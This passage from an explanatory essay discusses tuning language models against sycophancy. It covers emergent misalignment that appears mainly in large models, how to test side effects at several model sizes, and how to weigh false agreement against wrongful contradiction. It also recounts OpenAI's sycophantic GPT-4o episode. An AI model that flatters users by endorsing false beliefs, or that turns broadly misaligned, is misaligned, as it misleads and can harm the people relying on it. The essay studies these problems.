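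Side effects may carry over less well from small models to large ones. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment only in models with at least 200 billion parameters. The correlation between size and the strength of the effect was 0.67, but this is uncertain because they had only 13 models (the 95% interval is roughly 0.2 to 0.9). Training also matters, since Wang and colleagues cite work in which models with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time after different training. Still, a developer who tuned only a small model on insecure code could easily have concluded that the data was safe.

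A sensible approach is to use small models to choose a few promising methods, then run those at two or three increasing sizes. If wrongful contradiction rises from 3% to 5% to 8% as the model grows, the developer has good reason to expect trouble at full size. The developer should repeat the baseline, the control and all the side-effect tests on the model it plans to release. It should also try more than one amount of training there, because the best amount may change with model size.

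### Who decides what counts as better

An experiment can show that a model agrees less and contradicts more, but someone has to decide whether that is an improvement. In the worked case, 8,000 corrections prevent 17 false agreements per 1,000 claims and cause 108 wrongful contradictions. The tuned model is better only if agreeing with a false claim is more than about 6.4 times as harmful as contradicting a true one. That ratio could reasonably differ between a medical service and a brainstorming tool.

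The developer usually decides how a model should behave. OpenAI had a written policy discouraging sycophancy, and some testers felt uneasy about a sycophantic model, but until the problem became obvious, the company sided with the users who liked it. Popularity is a poor basis for this decision because people may enjoy answers that harm them or others. But experts and company staff don't represent everyone either. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledged that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference".

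Letting users choose a model's tone would resolve some of these disagreements, but developers still need a common limit on how often a model may endorse a dangerous false belief. They should consult the people likely to be harmed by each kind of mistake, and publish the target and limits before training begins.
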